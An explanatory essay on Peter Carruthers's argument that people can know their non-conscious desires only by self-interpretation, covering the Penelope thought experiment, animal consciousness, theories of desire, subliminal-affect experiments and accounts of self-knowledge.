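# Can an agent know its own non-conscious desires and judge whether their frustration harms it?

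## What does the argument about non-conscious desires say?

A non-conscious desire guides what a person thinks or does, although the person does not feel it or know of it directly. Psychologists and philosophers of mind disagree about whether people have such desires and how anyone could discover their own. Philosophers of welfare also ask whether a life goes worse when such a desire goes unfulfilled. The philosopher of mind Peter Carruthers discussed both self-knowledge and harm in one paragraph of *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), a paper about sympathy for animals. He argued that people know of their non-conscious desires only by interpreting themselves, as an outsider would interpret them, so a person who denies that the frustration of such a desire does any harm may well be wrong. He used the paragraph to retract a conclusion he had published seven years earlier.

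### Desires with and without feeling

In a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Carruthers describes desires as states that motivate actions, while beliefs guide them. A thirsty woman's desire to drink gets her out of her chair, and her belief that the tap is in the kitchen directs her there. This description of desire does not include feeling, although thirst usually has a feel. Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious when it has a feel, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it.

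Most of what people want is out of mind at any given moment. A father who wants his children to grow up healthy still wants it while he reads a train timetable. His desire is dormant rather than non-conscious. If someone asks about his children, it comes to mind at once, and he doesn't need to study his own conduct to find it. *Brute Experience* (Carruthers, 1989) treated beliefs the same way, counting a belief as conscious if the person who holds it readily has a thought with the same content. Carruthers owed the contrasting example, of a non-conscious belief, to Tim Williamson. A man arguing about functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, notices that he has been saying "we" when talking about functionalists and getting angry when anyone maligns their views. It strikes him as a discovery that he is one of them. If someone had asked him earlier, he might have said he was unsure.

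The man learned of his belief by self-interpretation, which means working out his own state of mind from evidence such as his behaviour, circumstances and feelings. His friends could have reached the same conclusion by other-interpretation, working from what they saw of him, and might have done so before he did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, an entry by Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro, gives an example of how a person can learn of a desire and still not feel it. Someone infers from a session with a psychiatrist that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. He now believes that he has the desire, but the feel that normally goes with it may be absent.

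### Higher-order thought theory

The best-known evidence that a mental state can guide behaviour without being felt comes from vision. A driver lost in thought steers round a double-parked lorry, then "comes to" with no idea of what he has been seeing for the past few minutes. He must have seen the lorry, or he would have hit it. This example is not decisive, since the driver may have felt the experience and forgotten it at once. Blindsight is harder to explain away. People with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in one region of the visual field, but when an experimenter asks them to guess whether an X or an O is there, they guess remarkably well. They can also reach for objects in that region with about 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

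If states of the same kind can occur with or without feeling, something must explain the difference, and higher-order theorists think it is awareness of the state. A thought about a lorry is first-order because it concerns the world, whereas a thought about seeing a lorry is higher-order because it concerns a mental state. According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when it is available to thoughts about it, or when such a thought occurs. The driver's perception of the lorry guided his steering, but he was in no position to think that he was seeing a lorry.

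Defenders of the theory disagree about whether availability is enough. David Rosenthal, its main proponent, requires an actual higher-order thought, which is usually itself unconscious. Carruthers objected that someone looking down on a city from a high window would then need a vast number of such thoughts at every moment, so he required only availability. Rosenthal replied that merely being disposed to think about a state does not make anyone aware of it. Carruthers also had to explain how availability could produce a feel. He argued that in a mind able to recognise its own perceptions as perceptions, a perception of green represents both the colour and the experience of the colour, and that the feel consists in this added content.

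Both versions require the higher-order thought to arise without inference, which is why the psychiatrist's patient can know about his murderous desire without having it consciously. But Rosenthal excludes only conscious inferences. If a woman unconsciously registers the spring in her step and unconsciously concludes that she is cheerful, then on his view she is consciously cheerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this part of his view as optional, but anyone who accepts it cannot equate the desires people know by self-interpretation with their non-conscious desires. Some unconscious self-interpretation would make a desire conscious.

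### Penelope

In chapter 8 of *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers imagined a woman, Penelope, whose leg pains are never conscious. The pains still make her rub her leg, and severe ones make her scream and cry out. He had told much the same story in more detail in 1989, about a woman named Mary. If someone sticks pins into Mary's feet, she grimaces, groans and tries very hard to make the person stop, while sincerely saying that she feels nothing. When she twists an ankle, she asks for something to help her relax and to stop her from limping and grinding her teeth, rather than for a painkiller. Her behaviour may have disturbed her at first, but by now she finds it only a nuisance.

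Carruthers knew of no such patient but thought one was possible in principle, because pain travels along two nervous pathways. The newer, faster one serves location and fine discriminations of feel, and the older, slower one produces the aversion, the wish for the pain to stop. Certain types of morphine suppress the older pathway, and patients who take them report that the pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. Mary would need the opposite condition, with only the older pathway working. Direct surgery might produce it, but a drug or natural injury seemed unlikely to, because the newer pathway spreads through many regions of the cortex. The women in these stories are therefore invented, and their reports are what Carruthers supposed such people would say about their pains.

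Carruthers tentatively concluded in 1992 that Penelope's pains are not a proper object of sympathy, mainly because she does not mind them. She may find it inconvenient not to be able to walk on a broken ankle, and other people may sympathise with that, but she is not distressed and asks for no comfort. He was blunter in 1989, when he described a doctor arriving at an accident where several people are hurt and Mary, whose legs are badly injured, is screaming the loudest. If she is not bleeding badly, he wrote, the doctor ought to see to the others first, and it would be moral weakness to do otherwise.

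The stories are about pain, but they depend on a desire, because something has to move Mary to fight off the person with the pins. People in ordinary pain consciously want it to stop. Mary cannot consciously want a pain she does not feel to stop, so Carruthers supposed in a footnote that non-conscious desires drive her avoidance, though he allowed that she might consciously want whatever is going on in her ankle to cease. By 1999 he had come to think that pain harms people only to the extent that they do not want it, which makes Mary's non-conscious desire central to the case. He also mentioned an example that does not involve pain, a person whose desires in some whole area of life are non-conscious. On something like his earlier view, one would doubt whether the frustration of those desires calls for sympathy, since the person does not consciously care about it.

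### The argument of 1999

In the later paper Carruthers wanted to know what makes frustration bad for someone, the feeling of it or the fact of learning that one has not got what one wanted. In human life the two almost always arrive together. Penelope had looked like a useful test because one and the same person has felt and unfelt states and can comment on the unfelt ones. Carruthers now held that her comments could not settle the matter, and his reasoning comes to this:

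1. Nobody can imagine a non-conscious desire from the inside. To imagine being in a mental state is to imagine what it is like, and a non-conscious desire is not like anything.
2. Subjects can know that they have such a desire only by self-interpretation, just as other people know of it by other-interpretation.
3. Conscious subjects tend to identify only with their conscious desires and to regard only those as their own.
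4. From the subject's own point of view, therefore, a non-conscious desire will seem to lie outside the subject.
5. The subject could therefore easily be mistaken in denying that the frustration of the desire does any harm.
6. On this question the subject is in no better position to judge than an observer.

Carruthers does not support these claims equally. He uses the limits of imagination and the need for self-interpretation to explain why people disown their non-conscious desires, but he gives no cases or experiments to show that they do disown them. He writes that conscious subjects are "apt" to identify only with conscious desires, which leaves room for some who also identify with non-conscious ones. His conclusions also differ in strength. A person can be fallible on a question and still be the best available judge of it, as most people are about whether they are tired. So the claim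 that Penelope is no better a judge than an observer is much stronger than the claim that she might be wrong, and it depends on her having no private source of information about the desire.

Suppose someone asks Penelope whether the pins harm her. She attends to how she feels, finds no distress and says no. But she would find no distress even if the frustration of her unfelt desire were bad for her, because nothing about that desire shows up in what she feels. Her denial is about equally likely whether or not the frustration harms her, so it gives no reason to prefer either view.

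Penelope's denial also cannot support a bystander who feels no pity for her. The bystander tries and fails to imagine her pain from the inside, and Penelope fails for the same reason. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same limitation of the imagination produces both judgments.

The argument means that Penelope's denial cannot be used as evidence that she is unharmed, because she may be mistaken. It does not show that she is harmed, and Carruthers did not claim that it does. If she one day announced that the pins had been harming her all along, that would carry as little special weight as her denial did. Carruthers called the appeal to Penelope unsuccessful, set cases like hers aside, and based his positive view on a different character, Phenumb, who consciously wants things but feels nothing when he gets or misses them.

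### Why it mattered for animals

The imaginary case of Penelope's legs mattered to Carruthers because he thought that most animals are like her in every part of their mental lives. He assumed in 1999 that only human beings, and perhaps the great apes, have conscious mental states, and that a state which is not conscious has no feel. Higher-order thought theory leads to this view of animals because it holds that a cat's pain is conscious only if the cat can think about its own experiences. If cats cannot do this, their pain feels like nothing. Carruthers acknowledged that this conflicts with common sense and suggested why. People often attribute mental states to a creature by imagining the world from its point of view, and imagined experiences always have a feel.

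In 1989 he wrote that the lives of animals might be "nothing but darkness", and that much of the time and money people spend on relieving animal pain ought to go to human beings. He thought that babies' pains were also non-conscious, but he exempted babies from this conclusion because the way adults respond to a baby's pain affects the person the baby will become.

If Penelope's indifference is not evidence, these conclusions lose one of their supports. Carruthers challenged another in the same paper by arguing that sympathy does not require imagination. On his account, someone can understand what a creature wants, recognize that it has failed to get it, and want to help, without imagining how the failure feels. He called the opposing view a "cognitive illusion", in which people mistake a feature of their own imagining for a condition on what deserves their concern. If he is right, it could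 be appropriate to sympathize with a sheep whose desires are frustrated even if sheep feel nothing.

Carruthers changed his mind about whether sympathy for unconscious suffering is appropriate, but left open whether morality requires it. *The Animals Issue* defends contractualism, an approach to ethics in the tradition of Kant and Rawls, and on that basis denies that animals have moral rights. In a later essay, Carruthers still maintained that sympathy for unconscious suffering can be appropriate without anyone having a duty to feel that sympathy.

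A reader can take the argument seriously without accepting Carruthers's view of animals. He asked whether sympathy for a creature would be out of place if its sufferings had no feel. He pointed out that one can ask the same about zombies, hypothetical beings that function exactly as normal people do but have no phenomenal consciousness.

### Carruthers's later views on consciousness

In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers (2004) admitted that many readers would resist the positive case he had made in 1999, and that the frustration of a desire, without any emotion of disappointment, is an extremely thin sort of harm. Still a higher-order theorist, he kept his conclusion but argued for it differently, claiming that pain and grief can be real suffering in a creature without phenomenal consciousness. In *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (2005), he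 challenged the widespread belief that a lack of phenomenal consciousness would radically divide animals from human beings.

Carruthers has since given up all higher-order theories. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he defends global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when working memory sustains it, making it available to the many mental systems that draw on working memory. According to Jonathan Simon's review of the book, Carruthers had once believed that workspace theory failed to meet one of the conditions that any theory of consciousness must satisfy. He came to think that it meets them all, as his old theory does, and is simpler.

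Carruthers now says that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals' states are conscious, whereas he used to say that they are non-conscious. *The Positive Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog, sets out his reasoning. It starts from the way people think about their own experience, by inwardly pointing to it as "this". To ask whether a monkey has states like *this* is to ask whether the monkey would judge that it has such a state if the dispositions behind one's own use of the word were at work in its mind. But a monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own experiences, and its mind would be very different from the one the question was about. The test therefore has no answer for monkeys or for human infants. Carruthers adds that this doesn't matter, because once people know how an animal's mind resembles and differs from an adult human mind, there is nothing more to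 find out.

Simon is not persuaded, because a concept may refer to the most natural of several candidate categories even when nothing in the user's dispositions settles that it does. If "this" works that way, there is a fact about the monkey that people don't know. He also observes that the book's moral chapter is more modest than its subtitle, *The Consciousness Questions Laid to Rest*. Carruthers shows there that a reasonable account of why pain and frustrated desire are bad can do without phenomenal consciousness, but he does not refute those who think that only felt states matter.

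Through all these changes, Carruthers has kept the idea that sympathy can rest on an outsider's understanding of what a creature wants, and he repeats it for general readers on OUPblog. His comparison between Penelope and a sheep no longer works, because he can no longer say that the sheep's pain is definitely unfelt. He still holds that any given mental state in an adult human is either conscious or unconscious, so the 1999 argument still applies to adult humans, provided that some of their desires really are unconscious. A separate change, in his later work on self-knowledge, causes more trouble for the argument. He came to think that people discover many of their ordinary desires by interpretation too. If that is right, the need for self-interpretation cannot by itself explain why Penelope's unfelt desires should seem less her own than her other desires.

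## Do people have desires of which they are not conscious?

Penelope is imaginary, so her case cannot show that anyone has a non-conscious desire. Carruthers's argument applies to actual people only if something in them functions as a desire, has no feel, and stays hidden when they look for it. Much of what people call unconscious desire does not meet all three conditions.

### Dormant, unattended, repressed and unfelt desires

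Dormant desires, such as the father's wish that his children grow up healthy, don't help the argument, because people can discover them without interpreting themselves. They also have very little effect while dormant. Carruthers observed that someone can learn that something he wants will not happen and still not be frustrated, if the desire is dormant when he hears the news and he isn't thinking about the news when the desire returns.

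A desire can also escape notice because attention is elsewhere. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes a driver who has lost control of a car and is too busy trying not to crash to notice his terror. He realises how frightened he was only when the car stops and he sees how far his fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. Similarly, a guest at a dull party may drift towards the door for ten minutes without noticing that she wants to leave, until a friend asks whether she is going.

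Such states may be felt. As Mogensen says, the driver's fear counts as unconscious only if attention controls what enters consciousness, which is controversial. Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, distinguish phenomenal from reflective consciousness. Someone at a cocktail party hears a remark from a nearby group without registering it, but can recall it a moment later. In the paper's terms, the experience was phenomenally conscious but reflectively unconscious, meaning that the person felt it but had not yet noticed it. If the guest's desire to leave is like that, she can notice it just by turning her attention to it.

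Repression is one explanation of why a person is unaware of a desire. The psychiatrist's patient who wants to kill his boss may be hiding the desire from himself because it horrifies him. The argument applies to him if the desire affects what he does and has no feel, whatever the reason he is unaware of it. Penelope, by contrast, has no motive for hiding her leg pains from herself.

The argument requires a desire that is currently affecting the person's behaviour but that the person cannot feel, even when attending to it. If the desire had no such effect, there would be no behaviour to interpret, and if the person could feel it by attending to it, they would have a way of finding it that observers lack. Implicit motives, the lasting dispositions that psychologists measure indirectly because self-report tracks them poorly, may include some desires of this kind.

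### The functional account

Many philosophers think people can have non-conscious desires because they hold a functional account of desire. On this account, a desire is a state that combines with a person's beliefs to produce behaviour that tends to bring about some state of affairs, which is the desire's content, or what the desire is for. Smithies opposes this view in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, but describes a version of it on which to desire that something be so is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes will make it more likely.

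Suppose a man wants to avoid his brother. If he believes his brother is in the kitchen, he leaves by the front door, and if he believes his brother is in the front garden, he leaves through the kitchen. The desire explains why his route changes when his belief does, and the explanation doesn't involve a feeling. If he sincerely denied wanting to avoid his brother and felt no reluctance to meet him, but kept changing his route, he would still have the desire on the functional account. The example also suggests how to tell a desire from a habit. A man who uses the front door out of habit will keep using it when his brother moves to the front garden.

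In 1999, Carruthers thought that a hungry animal's desire to eat is frustrated if that desire and the awareness of not eating are active together in the part of its mind that works out what to do. The animal doesn't have to believe that it has the desire. He compared this with surprise, which requires a belief and a perception that contradicts it, but no thought about the belief. He also suggested measuring a desire's strength by what the creature would choose to satisfy first, and how much it would give up to do so, rather than by how intense anything feels.

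The functional account may attribute desires too widely. People say that companies want things, and Mogensen thinks there are good philosophical reasons to take this literally, yet nobody feels sympathy for Samsung. He responds by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are motivated to bring about. In the attitudinal sense, they want only what they find attractive or look forward to. President George H. W. Bush was using the attitudinal sense when he said he hadn't wanted to make a concession to the Democrats over the deficit but felt he had to.

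Mogensen takes an attitudinal desire to involve a disposition to have some positive affective state, such as an emotion, towards what the person wants. He accepts that behavioural desires can be unconscious. Whether attitudinal desires can be unconscious depends on whether emotions and similar states can be.

### Must a desire be able to become conscious?

John Searle argued in the early 1990s that every mental state is at least potentially conscious. He started from the fact that people want things under one description and not another. Someone who has never heard of chemical formulas may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Searle thought that facts about behaviour and neurons could never fully determine which of these a person wants, and that only an actual or possible conscious thought could. On his view, a brain state that could never become conscious might affect behaviour,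 but it would not be a desire for anything in particular.

A functionalist can reply that the person's beliefs help to settle the matter, since he will reach for a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H₂O". Searle would answer that there will always be some pairs of descriptions that no behaviour can distinguish. Mogensen acknowledges the controversy but assumes, without argument, what he takes to be the mainstream view, that desires need not be even potentially conscious. Penelope might keep her desire even if Searle is right, because he required only that a state could become conscious in principle and allowed that repression or brain damage might prevent this in practice.

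Smithies ties desire more closely to feeling. On his hedonic theory, to desire something is to feel pleasure when imagining having it or displeasure when imagining not having it, or to be disposed to have such feelings. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If a quirk of someone's nerves gave her pleasant sensations in her toes whenever she imagined rain, she would not therefore want rain. On this theory, an occurrent desire, one that is present to the mind at the time, is itself a feeling.

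One of Smithies's arguments uses Warren Quinn's imaginary radioman, whose state makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Smithies holds that when people desire something for its own sake, they have at least some reason to pursue it. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no desire to, though he is motivated to. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the opposite case. They are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour, but they can want sunshine because they can enjoy the thought of it.

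A functionalist could insist that radioman has a desire, though a pointless one, and reject the premise that desires always supply reasons. Smithies admits that philosophers dispute this premise. His theory also has some odd results. It implies that a man who trudges through the heat to buy beer may not want to walk there, unless something about getting closer to the beer pleases him. It also implies that someone who does her duty but takes no pleasure in the thought of it has no desire to do it.

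Dispositions can exist without ever being triggered, so the hedonic theory does not obviously rule out non-conscious desires. But it matters why the person never feels the pleasure. Imagine a woman who has never thought about living by the sea but would be delighted by the idea if she did. Her desire is merely dormant, since a friend's question would be enough to bring on the pleasure.

Smithies describes a more difficult case, in which Barbara is watching a game in a bar and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She feels nothing when he agrees, because depression has left her numb. According to Smithies, the depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure without removing it. Barbara knows what she wants. If she did not, and only her request to the bartender revealed it, she would have the sort of desire that the argument needs, one that guides her behaviour without any feel and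 that she could discover only by interpreting herself.

On the hedonic theory, Penelope has such a desire if she is disposed to feel displeasure but something is blocking it, and not if she lacks the disposition. Smithies concedes that it is hard to say in more basic terms what distinguishes a masked disposition from one that has gone. He regards this as a problem for the analysis of dispositions in general rather than for his theory.

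Carruthers now explains desire in terms of pleasure too, but he thinks the pleasure can be unconscious. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his 2025 book, he describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. His example of unconscious pleasure is the reward signals that structures beneath the cortex receive from the gut in response to sugar and fat. If he is right, a desire could consist partly of pleasure and still not be felt. Smithies thinks pleasure is a feeling, so he could not count an unfelt signal from the gut as pleasure. Freud also thought that feelings could not be unconscious.

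### Masked faces and a lemon-lime drink

Some psychologists have tried to produce such feelings in the laboratory. *What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) claims that people can have a positive or negative reaction that changes how much they drink without being at all aware of it. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) reports two experiments designed to show this.

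In the first, 39 students rated their thirst and hunger and then sorted neutral faces by gender. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. In the key trials, this face was happy for some students and angry for others. After eight trials, each student received a pitcher of Kool-Aid and drank as much as they liked, while the experimenters secretly measured the amount. The students also rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, either just before or just after drinking.

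Thirsty students poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but their ratings of their feelings did not differ. In the second experiment, participants tasted only a small sample. Thirsty participants wanted more of the drink and were willing to pay more for it after happy faces, but their moods again did not differ, this time on a 20-item questionnaire. When Winkielman and colleagues followed up with faces of the opposite expression, they found no significant difference in either experiment. They suggested that the students had grown used to the faces, or that a reaction is hard to reverse once it has begun.

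Shevrin and colleagues doubt that the masked faces were fully unconscious. Winkielman and colleagues had checked this by flashing a masked face and asking participants which of two faces it was. Participants chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But Shevrin and colleagues point out that the two faces always had the same expression and differed in gender or ethnicity. The test therefore could not show whether participants could tell a smile from a frown. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people could tell the two expressions apart with exposures that were probably at least as hard to see.

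This criticism affects the case for unconscious desire only indirectly, because a person can see a smile clearly without feeling its effect on her. But a participant who dimly saw the smile may also have dimly felt something. Mogensen mentions a similar worry, that the participants' feelings changed too subtly or too briefly for them to notice.

Shevrin and Jaak Panksepp disagreed about whether affect can be unconscious, so they designed experiments together. They flashed pleasant and unpleasant words so briefly that participants could not detect whether anything had appeared. When the words switched between pleasant and unpleasant, participants did not report feeling more or less pleasant, but they did report a change in how powerful they felt. On the scale for power, their marks averaged 8.2 centimetres along after pleasant words and 7.2 after unpleasant ones. In a second experiment, the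 averages were 7.2 and 6.5. Shevrin and Panksepp could not determine whether the words had aroused an unconscious affect or had simply caused a conscious change of mood. Their result also raises a problem for the first drinking experiment, because students rated only pleasantness and arousal and could have felt different in some way that those ratings did not cover.

A later study from Winkielman's own laboratory gives the drinking effect some support. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) showed happy and angry faces to 50 students. One group saw each face for 10 milliseconds and the other for 200, which is long enough to see it consciously. The 10-millisecond group drank an average of 34 grams after happy faces and 27 after angry ones. Those who could see the faces drank 41 and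 32 grams. With the two groups combined, the difference in drinking was only just statistically significant, and it appeared only among thirsty students. The difference in how much they poured was not significant.

Mood ratings stayed the same even among students who saw the faces clearly, so the absence of a reported feeling does not depend on hiding the faces. Perhaps both groups had a reaction they did not feel, or the reaction was too slight for the scale to pick up. Winkielman and Gogolushko say they would need much larger samples to show that mood was unaffected, and they call any conclusion about unconscious emotion in these experiments "tentative".

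Even if the reaction was real and unfelt, it wasn't a desire for the drink. The students who drank more were already thirsty and had said so before the first face appeared. In the second of the 2005 experiments, they also reported wanting more. They were conscious of their desire but not of something that had made it stronger.

Masked happy faces also lead people to rate unfamiliar Chinese characters more favourably, so the reaction was not specifically about the drink either. In HealthDay's *Subliminal Smiles Can Sway You*, Winkielman likens happy faces to a general "go" signal. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge similarly suggests that thirst makes the brain respond more strongly to a drink, and that the unconscious reaction strengthens or weakens this response. This changes how much someone values a thing she already wants. Penelope's desire would need its own content,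 that the pain should stop, and she has no conscious desire with that content for an unconscious reaction to strengthen.

### Wanting and liking

Much of Berridge's work separates "liking", the pleasure an animal takes in a reward, from "wanting", the pull that the reward exerts on its behaviour. The two usually occur together. He keeps both words in quotation marks because he is not using them in quite their ordinary senses.

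His experiments with rats, as Smithies describes them, show that wanting and liking can each occur without the other. Rats with raised levels of the brain chemical dopamine run faster towards sugary food but do not lick their lips any more often when they eat it. They even go after food that makes them show signs of disgust, such as wiping their mouths and shaking their heads. Rats with very little dopamine take hardly any interest in food and may starve unless fed, yet they show the usual signs of pleasure when they taste sugar.

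A functionalist can say that dopamine changes how much the rats want food. Smithies thinks it more likely that the rats with extra dopamine are like radioman, in that they are driven towards food without taking pleasure in the thought of eating it. On Carruthers's recent account, a desire includes both the pleasure that figures in decisions and an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. Extra dopamine might therefore strengthen only the urge. Whichever description is best, the experiments show that motivation and pleasure can vary separately. They don't show that either is unconscious, because rats cannot report what they feel.

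R. J. Lamb and colleagues reported in 1991 that former opioid users would work for doses of morphine that they did not rate above placebo. They did not keep working for placebo, so habit alone does not explain their behavior. This is better evidence of unconscious desire than the masked faces, because the drug users were pursuing something in particular. But they presumably knew that they were working for an injection and could have said so. Their ratings don't show that they were unaware of wanting the drug, since people can consciously want something without knowing what keeps them wanting it.

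To find a non-conscious desire, rather than an unnoticed influence on a conscious one, an experimenter would have to look for people who behave like the man avoiding his brother. They would sincerely deny wanting something, even after attending closely to how they felt, but would change their behavior whenever they learned of a better way to get it. The drinking experiments could not have revealed this pattern, because the pitcher was always in front of the students and their beliefs about how to get a drink never changed. The functional account explains how such a desire is possible, but these experiments do not show that anyone has one.

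## How do people find out what they want?

Ruth, a hypothetical employee, says she wants a promotion but keeps spoiling her chances. One year she applies a day late. The next year she picks a quarrel with the director who is about to interview her. Then her firm replaces the interviews with a written report, and Ruth, who usually writes well, hands in a careless one. Her friends suspect she wants to fail. Ruth says she has been busy and unlucky, and when she considers her feelings about the job, she finds only eagerness and disappointment.

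Her friends could be wrong, since nerves or overwork would also explain a bad application. But Ruth's way of failing changed when the firm's rules changed, much as the man avoiding his brother changed his route, and this suggests a desire rather than a habit. If her friends are right and she does not feel her wish to fail, then according to Carruthers she can learn of it only by interpreting herself. If she had another way of finding out, it would be harder for him to claim that she is no better a judge than her friends.

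People do seem to know some things about themselves without consulting any evidence. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, gives the example of knowing that he has a headache. He contrasts this with knowing that he was born in New Westminster, British Columbia, which he knows from the sort of evidence that anyone could use. Philosophers disagree about which of these a person's knowledge of her own desires resembles.

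### A mechanism that detects desires

Inner-sense theories make knowing a desire most like knowing a headache. According to *Introspection, transparency, and desire* (Roche, 2023), these theories posit specialised mechanisms for monitoring one's own mind. When a woman wants a drink, such a mechanism registers her desire and produces the belief that she wants a drink, so she doesn't have to infer it from watching herself walk to the tap.

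If such a mechanism had registered Ruth's wish to fail, she would presumably know about it. An inner-sense theorist must suppose that the mechanism missed the wish, or that something kept the result from her. Neither would be surprising, because a mechanism can detect most desires without detecting all of them. Alvin Goldman, who defends an inner sense, also allows that people sometimes read their own minds as they read other people's. He needs this to explain how they can give sincere but invented accounts of themselves. So he could agree with Carruthers that Ruth must fall back on interpretation, but he would say this is because her inner sense is limited, and that a better one would have detected the wish.

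A mechanism might even detect the wish without making Ruth feel it. Suppose a reliable mechanism produces the thought "I don't want this job" while she is on the bus, though she feels no reluctance and hasn't been thinking about her record. Smithies would deny that she is justified in believing it. He thinks reliability is not enough for justification, and cites cases of clairvoyance, in which someone forms accurate beliefs about distant events without grounds. If he is right, Ruth would have to check the thought against her late application and her quarrel, and then she would be interpreting herself. Philosophers who think reliability is enough could say she already knew on the bus. On their view, Carruthers's claim depends on how human brains happen to work.

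### Judging whether the promotion is desirable

Other philosophers think people can know their own minds without any special mechanism. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that a person asked whether he believes there will be a third world war thinks about world affairs, not about himself. Once he judges there will be a war, he can say he believes it. Philosophers call this method transparency, because the person looks through the question about his mind to a question about the world.

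Alex Byrne has extended the method to other mental states, including desire. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), Crispin Wright's discussion of Byrne's book, points out that Evans did not suggest that the idea could fully explain even how people know their beliefs. The method needs changing for desire, since people often want things to be different from how they are. Byrne proposes that a person asks whether something is desirable, meaning that it has qualities such as being pleasant or excellent. If she judges that it is, she concludes that she wants it.

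Roche defends this proposal and adds that the judgement must take everything into account. In his example, learning the tuba would be desirable in some respects, because he values music and knows a great teacher. But he has no time, prefers string instruments and has a bad back, so he judges that learning it would be undesirable on the whole and concludes that he doesn't want to.

Ruth can do the same with the promotion. The work would be more interesting and the pay better, and she cares more about these than about the longer hours, so she concludes that she wants it. Then she asks whether failing would be desirable. It clearly would not, so she concludes that she has no wish to fail. If she does have that wish, the method has led her to a false answer. Her use of the method would also explain why she denies the wish so sincerely, since she has considered the matter carefully and has nothing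 to hide.

Roche accepts that the method works only if people's desires mostly match their judgements of what is desirable. He thinks they do, because the same causes often produce both. His interest in personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* and judge that watching it would be desirable. He offers two explanations for the exceptions, using the example of Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit but keeps checking his watch before his break and can't stop picturing a cigarette. Sinclair may have an urge rather than a desire. Or he may have a desire and infer it from his behaviour, his feelings and the words running through his head. This evidence can lead him to skip asking whether smoking is desirable, or to reject the answer.

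Roche suggests that urges are always conscious, and Ruth's wish to fail is not, so the distinction between urges and desires doesn't give her another way to know about it. On Roche's account too, Ruth would have to infer her wish from evidence, but the reason would be that the wish conflicts with her judgement, not that it lacks a feel.

The difference matters when there is no conflict. Suppose Ruth's brother wants their father's approval, and this desire guides much of what he does, but he never feels it. He asks himself whether his father's approval would be a good thing, decides that it would, and concludes that he wants it. His conclusion is true, and he reached it without studying his conduct or feelings. If the method is reliable for desires like his, he knows of a non-conscious desire without interpreting himself, and Carruthers's claim is false. Roche recommends the method for desires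 that have no felt qualities. But it may be less reliable for them, because a desire that never enters someone's deliberations has fewer chances to influence his judgements, or to fade when they change.

Two other defenders of transparency would describe Ruth differently. Jordi Fernández holds that people ascribe desires to themselves on the basis of their grounds for those desires. Ruth might realize that promotion would make her a close friend's manager. If she saw this as a reason to stay in her current job, she could recognize her wish to stay, but she couldn't if the reason never occurred to her. Richard Moran thinks that a person ordinarily knows what she wants by making up her mind about what is worth wanting. As Lawlor (2009) explains in *Knowing What One Wants*, someone may learn from a therapist that she has a desire she can't endorse, but Moran would not count this as ordinary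 self-knowledge, because she would be estranged from the desire.

Lawlor objects that Moran has confused two questions, what to want and what one wants. Ruth has answered the first, but her friends were asking the second. Lawlor makes a similar objection to Sydney Shoemaker, who thinks that being rational and having the concept of desire is enough to know one's desires. He suggests that a rational person who wants something will say yes if someone asks, "Shall I give you this?" Ruth would certainly say yes to the promotion. But people often don't know how to answer such a question until they have noticed how they react to it.

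### Imagining success and failure

Lauren Ashwell describes a man who seems to learn more about what he wants from his reaction than from his judgement. Sitting on a couch, he judges that a bike ride would be desirable and that staying put would be too, yet he knows that he doesn't want to go cycling. Ashwell suggests that he knows this because the ride looks unappealing to him. Roche replies that the man may really judge the ride to be undesirable on the whole, or may infer his lack of desire from evidence. Both replies are possible, but Ashwell's explanation is closer to what people often do when they are unsure what they want, which is to picture the thing and see how they feel.

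In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus asks how a hungry person can find out what she wants by looking at a menu. He asks only about desires that involve the prospect of pleasure. Smithies answers that to know whether she wants another glass of wine, a woman need only imagine having one and notice whether the thought pleases her. On his hedonic theory, the pleasure is itself the desire, so she doesn't have to infer the desire from the pleasure.

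Ruth could try this by imagining the letter that offers her the job, and then the letter that turns her down. If the rejection brings a rush of relief, she has learned something her friends could not have seen. On Smithies's theory, she would know by introspection that part of her wants to fail, even if the thought of success also pleases her, since people can have conflicting desires. But she would have to check whether the pleasure was in failing or only in imagining it. Someone can enjoy picturing gruesome scenes without taking pleasure in the scenes themselves, and Ruth might enjoy imagining a dramatic failure in the same way.

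If Ruth feels relief, her wish was not non-conscious in the sense Carruthers needs. It was dormant, and imagining the rejection brought it to mind. If she feels nothing, Smithies has to say either that she doesn't want to fail, even though something drives her to fail, or that something is masking her disposition to feel pleased. Ruth couldn't discover a masked desire by introspection until the mask was removed. So Smithies's method either makes the wish conscious or leaves Ruth to find it some other way.

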